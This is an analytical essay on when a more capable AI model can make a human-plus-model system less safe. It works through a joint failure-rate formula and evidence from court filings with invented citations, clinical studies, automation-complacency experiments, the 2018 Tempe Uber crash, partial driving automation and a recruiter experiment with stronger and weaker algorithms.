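# When a more capable AI model makes the human-plus-model system less safe

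## What a joint system is and how a better model can lower its safety

People usually supervise the AI models they use. A lawyer asks a chatbot for a draft brief and reads it before filing. A radiologist looks over a scan on which software has already marked a suspicious spot. A person and an AI model working on the same task form a joint system, and its safety depends on the final outcome, such as the brief the lawyer files or the diagnosis the patient receives. An error by the model does no harm if the person corrects it.

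A more accurate model often makes such a system safer, but some researchers argue that it can also have the opposite effect. Improving the model would make the whole system safer if the person kept checking its output as carefully as before. But people check more or less carefully depending on what they find.

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Imagine a lawyer who has read about that case and looks up every citation. With an early chatbot, the lawyer catches made-up cases every week. With a better one, months go by in which every citation is real, and looking them all up starts to feel like a waste of the client's money. The lawyer looks up half of them, then only the odd-looking ones. The drafts now contain fewer made-up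 cases, but each one is more likely to reach the filing. Whether the client is safer depends on which of these changes is larger.

### The joint failure rate

Let q be the model's error rate, the share of tasks on which its output is wrong. Let m be the miss rate, the share of those errors that the person lets through, so that the final outcome is wrong as well. And let o be the share of the model's correct outputs that the person spoils, by overruling them or by "fixing" what was fine. The joint failure rate F, the share of all tasks that end with a wrong outcome, is then

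F = q·m + (1 − q)·o

Suppose for now that o is zero, so the person never damages a correct output. Suppose also that the model is wrong 5% of the time and the person misses 20% of its errors. In 1,000 tasks, the model makes 50 errors, the person catches 40, and 10 get through. F is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1.0%. If a new model is wrong only 2% of the time, but the person becomes less attentive and misses 60% of its errors, then the model makes 20 errors, the person catches 8, and 12 get through. F is now 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2%. The joint system fails more often even though the model makes fewer than half as many errors.

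The break-even miss rate here is 50%, since 0.02 × 0.50 is again 1.0%. More generally, a model that makes k times fewer errors lowers F only if the miss rate rises less than k-fold. In the example, k is 2.5 but the miss rate tripled, so F rose.

This effect has a limit because a miss rate cannot exceed 100%. The first pair failed on 1.0% of tasks, so a model that is wrong on fewer than 1.0% of them fails less often than that pair even if nobody checks its work. When o is zero, a better model can make the system less safe only if it is wrong more often than the old model and its checker together.

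The effect of a better model on joint safety depends on whether m changes when q does. A common way of estimating joint reliability assumes that m stays fixed. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, considers a laboratory worker who spots 80% of hazards, and multiplies that worker's error rate by the AI's. With an AI that spots 60% of hazards, 8% go unnoticed; with one that spots 70%, 6% do. In the notation above, m is 20% in both cases and o is zero, so a better model can only help. Radpour also considers a tired worker, whose miss rate rises to 50%, but not one who relaxes because the AI is good. Radpour does acknowledge the risk of overreliance in the text, calling the situation most dangerous when people defer uncritically to wrong outputs.

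Leaving out o simplified the example but also biased it, because people do spoil correct outputs. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* calls this habit *verschlimmbessern*, a German verb for making a thing worse by trying to improve it, and attributes it mainly to the need of the person accountable for a decision to contribute something. Someone who relies more on a model will miss more of its errors but will also spoil fewer of its correct outputs. Suppose the person with the weaker model spoils 1% of correct outputs and the person with the better model spoils none. F is then 1.95% with the weaker model and 1.2% with the better one, so the better model now gives the lower F even though the miss rate still triples. A rise in missed errors therefore doesn't by itself prove that the joint system got worse.

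*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gathers counts from seven clinical studies in which clinicians judged a case alone, saw an AI output, and then made a final decision. In one study, 12 radiologists read knee MRI scans with a simulated AI. In another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed video clips of colorectal lesions with a real tool. These counts give the following values.

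| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate (q) | 20% | 27% |
| Miss rate (m) | 34% | 58% |
| Correct outputs spoiled (o) | 20% | 5% |
| Joint failure rate (F) | 23% | 20% |
| Clinicians' error rate alone | 24% | 23% |

The two systems failed in different ways. In about seven in ten of the radiologists' final errors, the radiologist had rejected a correct AI output, nearly always by sticking to a mistaken first judgement. Four in five of the endoscopists' final errors were AI errors they failed to catch. In two-thirds of those misses, the endoscopist had already been wrong before seeing the AI's output. A miss rate therefore measures how often the human check fails, for whatever reason, rather than the share of errors that the AI caused.

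Miss rates near 60% also occur outside endoscopy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. When the model was wrong, 61% adopted its suggestion. Those who rejected it were right only 28.9% of the time. Rejecting a wrong answer without finding the right one still counts as a miss in the formula.

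### More uses, and riskier ones

A lower F doesn't always mean less harm, because expected harm is the failure rate F times the number of uses times the average severity of a failure. If a pair fails on 1.0% of 1,000 tasks, there are 10 failures. If a better model halves the rate to 0.5%, but the person hands over 3,000 tasks because the model has become so good, there are 15. If the person instead keeps to 1,000 tasks but chooses ones where a failure does three times as much harm, the 5 failures do as much harm as 15 of the original ones.

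However, people would have done many of those extra tasks anyway, and would have made mistakes too. Handing a task to the model adds harm only if the joint system does it worse than whoever did it before, or if nobody would have attempted it without the model.

Court filings show that greater exposure to a model's errors can increase harm, and also that better models can more than offset this effect. Langham (2026) counts 11 American cases with AI-invented material in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025, and 668 in 2026 by late July. Models did not improve steadily over those years. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models made up far fewer citations than GPT-3.5 had, but the rate rose again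 to 6.57% with the later GPT-5.1, which has since been superseded. Newer models also put more citations into each document and drew them from less familiar cases, which take longer to look up, so lawyers had more checking to do even where the error rate per citation did not rise.

The trend reversed in 2026. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who keeps a worldwide database of such cases, counted 462 filings in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits better models and tools, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Use was hardly shrinking. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year before. The decline in filings is evidence against any general rule that better models bring more harm, but it is limited evidence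 because the database holds only fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about. Hicks also describes AI-drafted arguments that quietly hurt the client, which a count of fake citations would miss.

AI use has also grown in programming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

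### Why the miss rate might rise

Researchers have proposed three main routes by which a better model could raise the miss rate.

The best-known way a better model can lower safety is automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less because it has been reliable. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* summarises an experiment in which recruiters with a higher-quality algorithm spent less effort on each résumé and made worse judgements than recruiters with a lower-quality algorithm.

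A more capable model can also make the system less safe by unexpectedly shifting the competence boundary, the line between the tasks a model does well and those it fails. A person who learned the old model's weak spots then checks the wrong things.

A more capable model may also produce such a convincing argument for a wrong answer that even a person who checks the answer accepts it.

All of these lead to overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Definitions across several fields agree that overreliance is typically unintentional, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). The remedy depends on how the overreliance arose. A reminder to pay attention may help a complacent reader, but it does little for someone who read every line and believed it. That person lacks failure predictability, which means being able to tell,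 before relying on an output, whether the model will be wrong on that task. One possible aid is calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is right nine times in ten when its stated confidence is 90%, a person can use that confidence to decide which outputs to check most carefully.

A more capable AI could also lower safety without raising the miss rate through one of these routes. In a mathematical model from *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a more capable AI can lower accuracy because the person double-counts evidence that they and the AI both hold.

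### Three comparisons

When people ask whether AI "helps", most mean whether the person is better off with it than without it, which compares the joint system with the person alone. Comparing the joint system with the model alone shows whether the person adds anything. Neither comparison changes the model, so neither directly tests whether a better model makes the pair worse. The only direct test is a strong-versus-weak comparison, in which people of the same kind do the same task, some with a more capable model and some with a less capable one, to see which pairs fail more often.

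In the knee study, the radiologists alone were wrong on 24% of cases, the AI alone on 20%, and the pair on 23%. The pair did better than the radiologists alone but worse than the AI alone, so one could accurately report the result as a success for AI assistance or as a failure of human oversight. Neither comparison shows how the same radiologists would have done with a better AI. Comparing them with the endoscopists in the table doesn't show this either. The endoscopists had a less accurate AI and a lower joint failure rate, but they were different doctors looking at a different organ with a different kind of tool, and any of those differences could explain the gap.

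There are many studies of the first two kinds. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled results from 420 papers and found that, on average, pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the person or the model was better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, calls doing better than the person alone "human augmentation" and doing better than both "human-AI synergy". A lack of synergy does not show that better models backfire, though it is often cited as if it did. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 5% to 2% while the pair's falls from 6% to 4%. The pair now trails the model by two points instead of one, but it is safer than before. In-Mind predicts that this gap will widen as AI advances, which could well happen even while every joint system improves.

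Counts over time, such as counts of court filings, aren't a comparison of strong and weak models either, because the people using the models and what they used them for also changed between 2023 and 2026. When someone cites a study for or against the claim, it helps to check first which comparison the researchers made.

### When the person is the last safeguard

For catastrophic risks, a human check is often the last chance to stop a model's error from causing harm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that governance frameworks for high-risk AI require people to keep control and make the final decision, but that an overseer's presence does not make the oversight reliable. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents with Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defence. CSET,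 the Georgetown research centre that published the study, concludes in its summary that a human in the loop "cannot prevent all accidents or errors".

Severity matters most here. A model that is wrong less often than the old pair failed is sure to lower the failure rate, but it may not lower the expected harm if its remaining errors fall on the gravest tasks. An average miss rate also doesn't show how often people miss errors on those tasks. A reviewer who catches most of a model's trivial errors can have a low miss rate and still approve the one command that shuts down a hospital's network. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) makes this objection to safety evaluations that report average performance, since frequent small benefits can hide a rare catastrophe.

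## Pilots and drivers who monitor reliable automation

Long before chatbots, engineers used people as the last safeguard against errors by automatic systems in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people are badly suited to this job and that better automation can make it harder. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not automate and the job of noticing when the automation goes wrong.

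Taking over requires skills that watching does not exercise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots and makes the process swing, then can't easily tell whether the fault or the correction is causing the swings. Operators also mostly take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but an emergency leaves no time for it. In 1983, plants still had operators who had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported concern that the next generation would lack those skills, and researchers now have a similar concern about doctors who work with AI.

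Laboratory studies of vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. If a plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator, the operator also can't check each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

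Bainbridge suggested alarms, regular simulator practice and a spell of manual control in every shift. She also said automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can bring the system under control. The most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

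These are reasons to expect the miss rate m in the joint failure formula to rise as the automation's error rate q falls, but we can't infer from them how much it rises.

### Steady and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation on a desktop computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 adults, describes the design in detail. Each participant used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, while the computer monitored four gauges. In every 10-minute block, 16 malfunctions moved a gauge's pointer out of its normal position. If the computer detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed it within four seconds. If the computer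 failed to detect it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press the right key.

The computer's reliability stayed constant for one group. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block for half of that group, and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes, so the average was the same in both groups.

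The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, people whose automation varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the computer missed, while detection in the constant-reliability group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring. The constant group then improved, but still caught fewer malfunctions than the varying group. Both groups had done similarly well when they monitored the gauges without automation, and the varying group did no worse at steering or fuel management.

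So people can miss a much larger share of failures in one automatic system than in another with the same average error rate. The researchers suggested that people who see the same performance block after block form an early view of the system and stop questioning it, while people who see its performance vary keep checking.

This experiment is often cited as evidence that people stop checking reliable automation, but it does not show that more reliable automation is less safe. In the constant group, about six people used a more reliable system and about six used a less reliable one. The two sets of people did not differ significantly in how well they caught failures, though with so few people the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The more reliable system left two malfunctions per block for the person to catch, and the less reliable one left seven. If people miss the same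 share of each, fewer than a third as many malfunctions go uncaught with the more reliable system. The researchers thought complacency might also limit performance with automation that was at least 99% reliable, but they did not test this.

In the second of the 1993 experiments, watching the gauges was the only task, and people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. So the complacent participants were able to see the failures, but they were busy with other tasks. The experimenters in the 1992 study had told participants to focus on the other two tasks while also asking them to supervise the computer, so it seems a little harsh to call this carelessness. Taking other work away from a supervisor might help more than a warning to stay alert.

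### How much of the job the automation does

Automation can become more capable without becoming more reliable, by taking over more of the job. In a hospital, a system might only flag abnormal symptoms, or it might also suggest a diagnosis, choose a treatment, or run the infusion pump. Researchers call how much of the job the system takes over the degree of automation. Many of them expect more automation to improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails. They call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

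In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis that supported this prediction. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, and used a rank correlation that runs from +1 (performance always improves with more automation) to −1 (it always gets worse). The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves, across nine. With more automation, workload and situation awareness (people's grasp of what the system was doing at that moment) also tended to fall, but both trends were weaker and varied a lot between experiments.

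The loss was largest at the step from systems that analyse information to systems that choose an action. In the six experiments that spanned this step, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure comes from six experiments at most, so its exact size is unreliable. A plausible explanation offered for this loss is that people who still have to choose what to do keep track of the situation and can carry on when the automation fails.

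These correlations don't measure the size of the gains and losses, because a big improvement and a tiny one can receive the same rank. We therefore can't determine from the meta-analysis whether worse performance in rare failures outweighed better performance the rest of the time. Also, most of the participants were students.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect in licensed nuclear crews, who worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different degrees of automated support. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness improved. Wickens and colleagues object that a valve in the plant failed while the support software kept working. This is a good objection, since the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation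 itself. They add that the study was small and did not measure routine performance. However, they concede that their own meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and that its relevance to such work remains open.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its data and video give this sequence:

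| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
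| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |

The software had more than five seconds of warning but made little use of it. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. Uber had added the one-second delay in braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible.

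The operator was streaming a television show and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Yet about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system signaled that it was disengaging, she took control within three seconds. The failure that led to the crash came with only a fifth of a second's notice, and Bainbridge had warned designers about this kind of failure.

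Uber relied on the operator to catch what its software missed, but made this harder. Less than five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). It had video of its operators at work but rarely reviewed it. It also had the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radar systems might interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its own braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate how well the braking would have worked. Still, Uber had turned off a simpler system that might have saved her life in order to run a more ambitious one.

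A single crash cannot show that better software raises the joint failure rate. Nobody knows how closely this operator would have watched a car that made mistakes every few minutes, and the NTSB inferred complacency from her behaviour without that comparison. But the crash does show that a miss rate depends on how much warning the software gives and whether the company puts a second person in the car, as well as on the person checking.

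### Cars that do part of the driving

Many ordinary cars now offer partial automation, which steers within a lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead while the driver watches the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, studied BMW and Nissan vehicles and found no sign that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that the cars' other safety features prevent (IIHS, 2024). An earlier analysis of the same vehicles used only insurance claims, which mixed motorway crashes with low-speed ones on residential streets, where drivers would probably have had the system off. The new study added police reports, so it could focus on rear-end and lane-departure crashes, the kinds that partial automation should prevent (Automotive Dive).

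Some driver-assistance features do appear to help. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, and it links adaptive cruise control to longer following distances and less tailgating. A collision warning alerts someone who is still driving, while partial automation takes over the routine work and leaves the driver to supervise. This difference could explain why collision warning shows a benefit and partial automation doesn't. That explanation would fit the evidence that people do worst after handing over the choice of action, but the crash data don't test it.

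The lack of a benefit has other possible explanations. The system might prevent some crashes by keeping a safe distance while driver inattention causes an offsetting number, or drivers may not use the system much. Evidence on attention does not settle the matter. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on, while others found about the same mental workload as in manual driving. Better crash records would help. IIHS's *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do* criticizes American regulators for not requiring complete data on crashes involving automation.

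Carmakers can influence how attentive drivers remain by building in safeguards that check whether the driver is watching and ready to take over. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that most of the safeguards it rated were not robust enough. Even a good crash study of cars with and without partial automation would not compare a stronger system with a weaker one.

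### Safer flying despite worse takeovers

Even so, flying became far safer over the same decades in which airlines automated their cockpits. Researchers who study complacency generally accept that automation helps overall. Slides on the lumberjack effect hosted by NASA, for example, start from the premise that automation reduces workload and increases safety. In Senate testimony after the Tempe crash, the NTSB put American road deaths in 2018 at 36,560, linked the large majority of them to human error, and said that automation could reduce the toll significantly. If automation rarely fails, crews can have fewer accidents than before even if they handle its failures much worse.

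The arithmetic supports this reply when the improvement is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old autopilot fails dangerously on one flight in 1,000 and crews miss 1% of those failures. If crews never cause an accident by interfering when the autopilot is working correctly, there are 10 accidents per million flights. A new autopilot fails on one flight in 100,000, but crews have grown used to it and miss 20% of its failures. The accident rate still falls to 2 per million flights, a fifth of what it was, although the crews' miss rate is twenty times higher. If crews missed every failure, the rate would return to 10 per million.

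A modest upgrade to the same autopilot is riskier. If it fails on one flight in 2,000 instead of one in 1,000, the improvement disappears once crews miss 2% of failures instead of 1%. Crews that start out catching nearly every failure have a lot of room to get worse, so a small rise in inattention can cancel a small technical gain.

Accident records alone can't separate these effects. They show the joint failure rate, or something close to it, but aircraft, training and air traffic control all changed over the same decades. Experiments on automation failures measure the miss rate, but often use automation that fails far more often than any airline would tolerate. To find out whether an upgrade made flying safer, researchers would need to compare the old and new systems with similar crews on similar flights, measuring the automation's error rate in service, the crews' miss rate, and the share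 of the automation's correct actions that crews spoil.

The miss rate is the hardest of these to measure, because real failures are too rare to count. Researchers could add artificial failures to real operations, but Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting the system. Simulators are safer, but crews expect failures in them. To get around this, a study could randomly assign crews to the old or the new autopilot, let them fly for many uneventful hours, and then stage a single failure without warning. Each crew would provide only one useful observation, so the study would need a great many crews.

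## Recruiters given a more accurate algorithm

Researchers can compare strong and weak AI much more easily in hiring than in aviation, because one recruiter can judge dozens of applications in an hour and the algorithm makes enough errors to measure. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, reports such an experiment with 181 professional recruiters he hired through a freelancing site. Popular accounts often cite it as proof that better AI makes people worse at their jobs.

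### How the experiment worked

Each recruiter decided whether to call 44 applicants for a software engineering job to interview, based only on their mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that measured adults' skills, including mathematics, so he knew which candidates were above the threshold and could score every decision as right or wrong. Recruiters saw each candidate's name and had to click to open sections of the CV, so he could count their clicks as well as measure their time.

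He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of 45 or 46. One group worked without AI. A second received recommendations from an algorithm that was right for about 75% of candidates, and a third from one that was right for about 85%. The last group received the true answers from the survey, presented as the advice of an almost perfect AI. The 85% algorithm was the best that about 400 software engineers had written for an earlier study, and the 75% algorithm combined two middling ones.

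Recruiters judged the first four applications without AI and the next eight with whatever AI their group was using. After each of these 12 decisions they learned whether they had been right, and none of the 12 affected their pay. They received no feedback on the remaining 32. Recruiters charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. After excluding 19 who failed an attention check, Dell'Acqua analysed 5,184 decisions by 162 recruiters. The comparison between the 75% and 85% algorithms uses data from 81 of these recruiters.

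He measured accuracy in two ways. The first was the share of decisions that were right. The second also included the recruiter's confidence, on a scale from 1 for an extremely confident mistake to 10 for an extremely confident right decision, so a hesitant mistake scored higher than a confident one.

### Why better advice could lower accuracy

Dell'Acqua expected the 75% algorithm to lead to better decisions than the 85% one, and he wrote a mathematical model to explain why. In the model, a share p of candidates are good enough and the rest are not. The AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Scores follow the density a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for the others, where a is the AI's precision. At a = 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score is useless. As a grows, good candidates' scores bunch up near 1 and the others' near 0.

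The recruiter uses Bayes' rule to turn the score into a probability P that the candidate is good:

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can now choose the more likely answer, which is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. Or the recruiter can study the application, which always reveals the truth but takes effort C. If a right decision is worth 1, studying is worth 1 − C. Studying is therefore worthwhile only when the score leaves enough doubt that P lies between C and 1 − C. C is less than 1/2, since otherwise studying would never be worthwhile.

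Suppose half of all candidates are good, C is 0.2, and a candidate scores 0.7. If a is 2, P is 0.70, so the recruiter studies the application and gets it right. If the AI is better and a is 3, the same score gives a P of 0.84. The recruiter is now confident enough to call the candidate without studying the application, and about 16% of the time makes a mistake that studying it would have prevented.

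Joint accuracy is therefore U-shaped in a. With a useless AI, the recruiter studies every application and gets them all right (unless p is so close to 0 or 1 that studying isn't worth the effort). A perfectly precise AI makes no mistakes. In between, the recruiter accepts some of the AI's mistakes. In the example, accuracy falls from 100% at a = 1 to 96% at a = 2, then rises to about 99% by a = 5.

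Even in this model, replacing a 75% algorithm with an 85% one doesn't always do harm. If half of candidates are good, an AI with precision a is right on its own with probability 1 − (1/2)^a, so a is 2 for the first algorithm and about 2.7 for the second. When studying takes little effort (C = 0.1), the better algorithm raises the joint failure rate from 1.0% to 1.6%. When C is 0.3, it lowers the rate from 9.0% to 7.1%, because the recruiter was already giving most applications little scrutiny and so mostly benefits from better advice.

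The weakest part of the model is its assumption that effort always yields the right answer. Because of this assumption, a useless AI leads to perfect decisions in the model, and Dell'Acqua can prove that distrusting the AI never hurts. He assumed this to keep the mathematics simple, and expects that if effort could fail, the curve would look more like a J than a U. But the real recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI. When people's best efforts are less accurate than the advice, studying an application and overruling the AI can easily make the decision worse.

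In an earlier paper, *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans showed in a theoretical model that an organisation is more likely to invest less in an AI's reliability if it wants its staff to keep making an effort.

### What the recruiters did

The table adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for the group without AI. His estimates adjust for recruiters' characteristics, such as education and hourly rate.

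| | No AI | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

All three groups with AI did better on average than the group without it, and the group with the perfect AI did best. Recruiters in that group still overruled 15% of the AI's recommendations, wrongly each time, even though they had read that more than 99% were correct.

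Recruiters with the 75% algorithm made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the 85% algorithm. The p-value is 0.52, so a gap at least this large would occur about half the time if the two algorithms led to equally good decisions. On the measure that includes confidence, the p-value is 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustment for experience and accuracy in the first four applications. The famous result is therefore borderline, and it depends on how sure recruiters felt as well as on whom they chose to interview.

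Some retellings overstate the results. Recruiters with the high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, though the difference wasn't significant. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence*, a popular book that Collins quotes, that their decisions were worse. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", but also notes that Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend simply deploying worse AI. He suggests designing AI that keeps people engaged.

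The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the other groups. Those with the 85% algorithm spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker algorithm seems to have made people think harder, rather than the better one making them less attentive. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm didn't click significantly more often, so they probably spent the extra time weighing its advice against what they had already opened.

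Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the 75% algorithm mainly to experienced recruiters. Compared with having no AI, it raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 points among the 72% of recruiters who reported considerable hiring experience, and by 0.4 points among the rest. But only 49 of the 162 recruiters were in the less experienced group, spread over four conditions, and the difference between the two effects is smaller than its standard error. There is also little evidence that recruiters learned to work with the 75% algorithm, since their advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second.

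We can roughly estimate from these averages how often recruiters accepted wrong recommendations and overruled correct ones. Each decision was a yes or a no, so overruling a wrong recommendation always gave the right answer. By this estimate, recruiters with the 85% algorithm accepted about 48% of its wrong recommendations and overruled 22% of its correct ones. Those with the 75% algorithm accepted only 5% of the wrong recommendations but overruled 31% of the correct ones.

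Such a large rise in the miss rate is hard to believe, because it implies that people who got more than a quarter of the applications wrong on their own caught 95% of an algorithm's mistakes, even though they had read that those mistakes concerned close calls. Small errors in the averages could distort the estimate. It is easier to establish that recruiters rejected a large share of the good advice. Recruiters with the 85% algorithm overruled 26% of its recommendations when only about 15% were wrong, and most of their final mistakes came from rejecting good advice, which isn't what one would expect if they had stopped paying attention.

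### Collins's objections

Collins points out that the better algorithm would have scored 85% on its own, but recruiters using it scored 74%. He would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. Whether or not that is right for hiring, these figures undermine the claim that the recruiters trusted the better algorithm too much, because they would have done better by following it every time.

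One of Dell'Acqua's estimates seems to show the opposite. He calculated that following the 85% algorithm more often lowered accuracy on the measure that includes confidence, though the result was significant only at the 10% level. He used the random assignment to one algorithm or the other to estimate the effect of following advice more often, which works only if the assignment affected accuracy solely through how often people followed advice. But the two algorithms also gave advice of different quality and led people to spend different amounts of time.

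Collins's other main objection is that the instructions praised the 85% algorithm more highly than the 75% one, and any of the differences in wording might have changed how hard recruiters worked. Recruiters read that the 85% algorithm had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, and that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates it chose. The 75% algorithm had been performing "well" and had made "some" mistakes, and the company was "pleased" with its candidates. Collins doubts that the numbers 75% and 85% made much difference, and suggests that describing the better algorithm more modestly might remove the problem.

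Recruiters could not have learned much about which algorithm they had from the eight practice rounds. On average, the 75% algorithm would get six of the eight right and the 85% algorithm nearly seven. Much of what recruiters believed must therefore have come from the descriptions. But companies also praise their better products more, so a buyer who wants to know what an upgrade will do may care about the combined effect of the algorithm and its description. The distinction matters a lot to designers, because a description is much easier to change than an algorithm.

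Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. That seems about right. The p-value of 0.52 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4 points worse to 2 points better for recruiters with the 85% algorithm. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the better algorithm did harm, but it makes it unlikely that the joint system gained anything close to the algorithm's own ten-point improvement.

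### Newer experiments that vary the AI

No direct replication seems to exist, but other researchers have randomly assigned people stronger or weaker AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether short stories about car accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true. Participants saw the verdicts of a fictitious lie detector that was right 54% or 89% of the time. The analysis covered 373 people who judged ten statements each.

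The researchers measured performance as the probability that a randomly chosen true statement is rated more trustworthy than a randomly chosen lie, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People using the weak detector scored 0.57, about the same as the detector alone at 0.54. People using the strong detector scored 0.76, while the detector alone scored 0.90. The better AI improved the joint system, but people's scores rose only about half as much as the detector's. Their ratings differed most from the AI's when it confidently labeled someone a liar.

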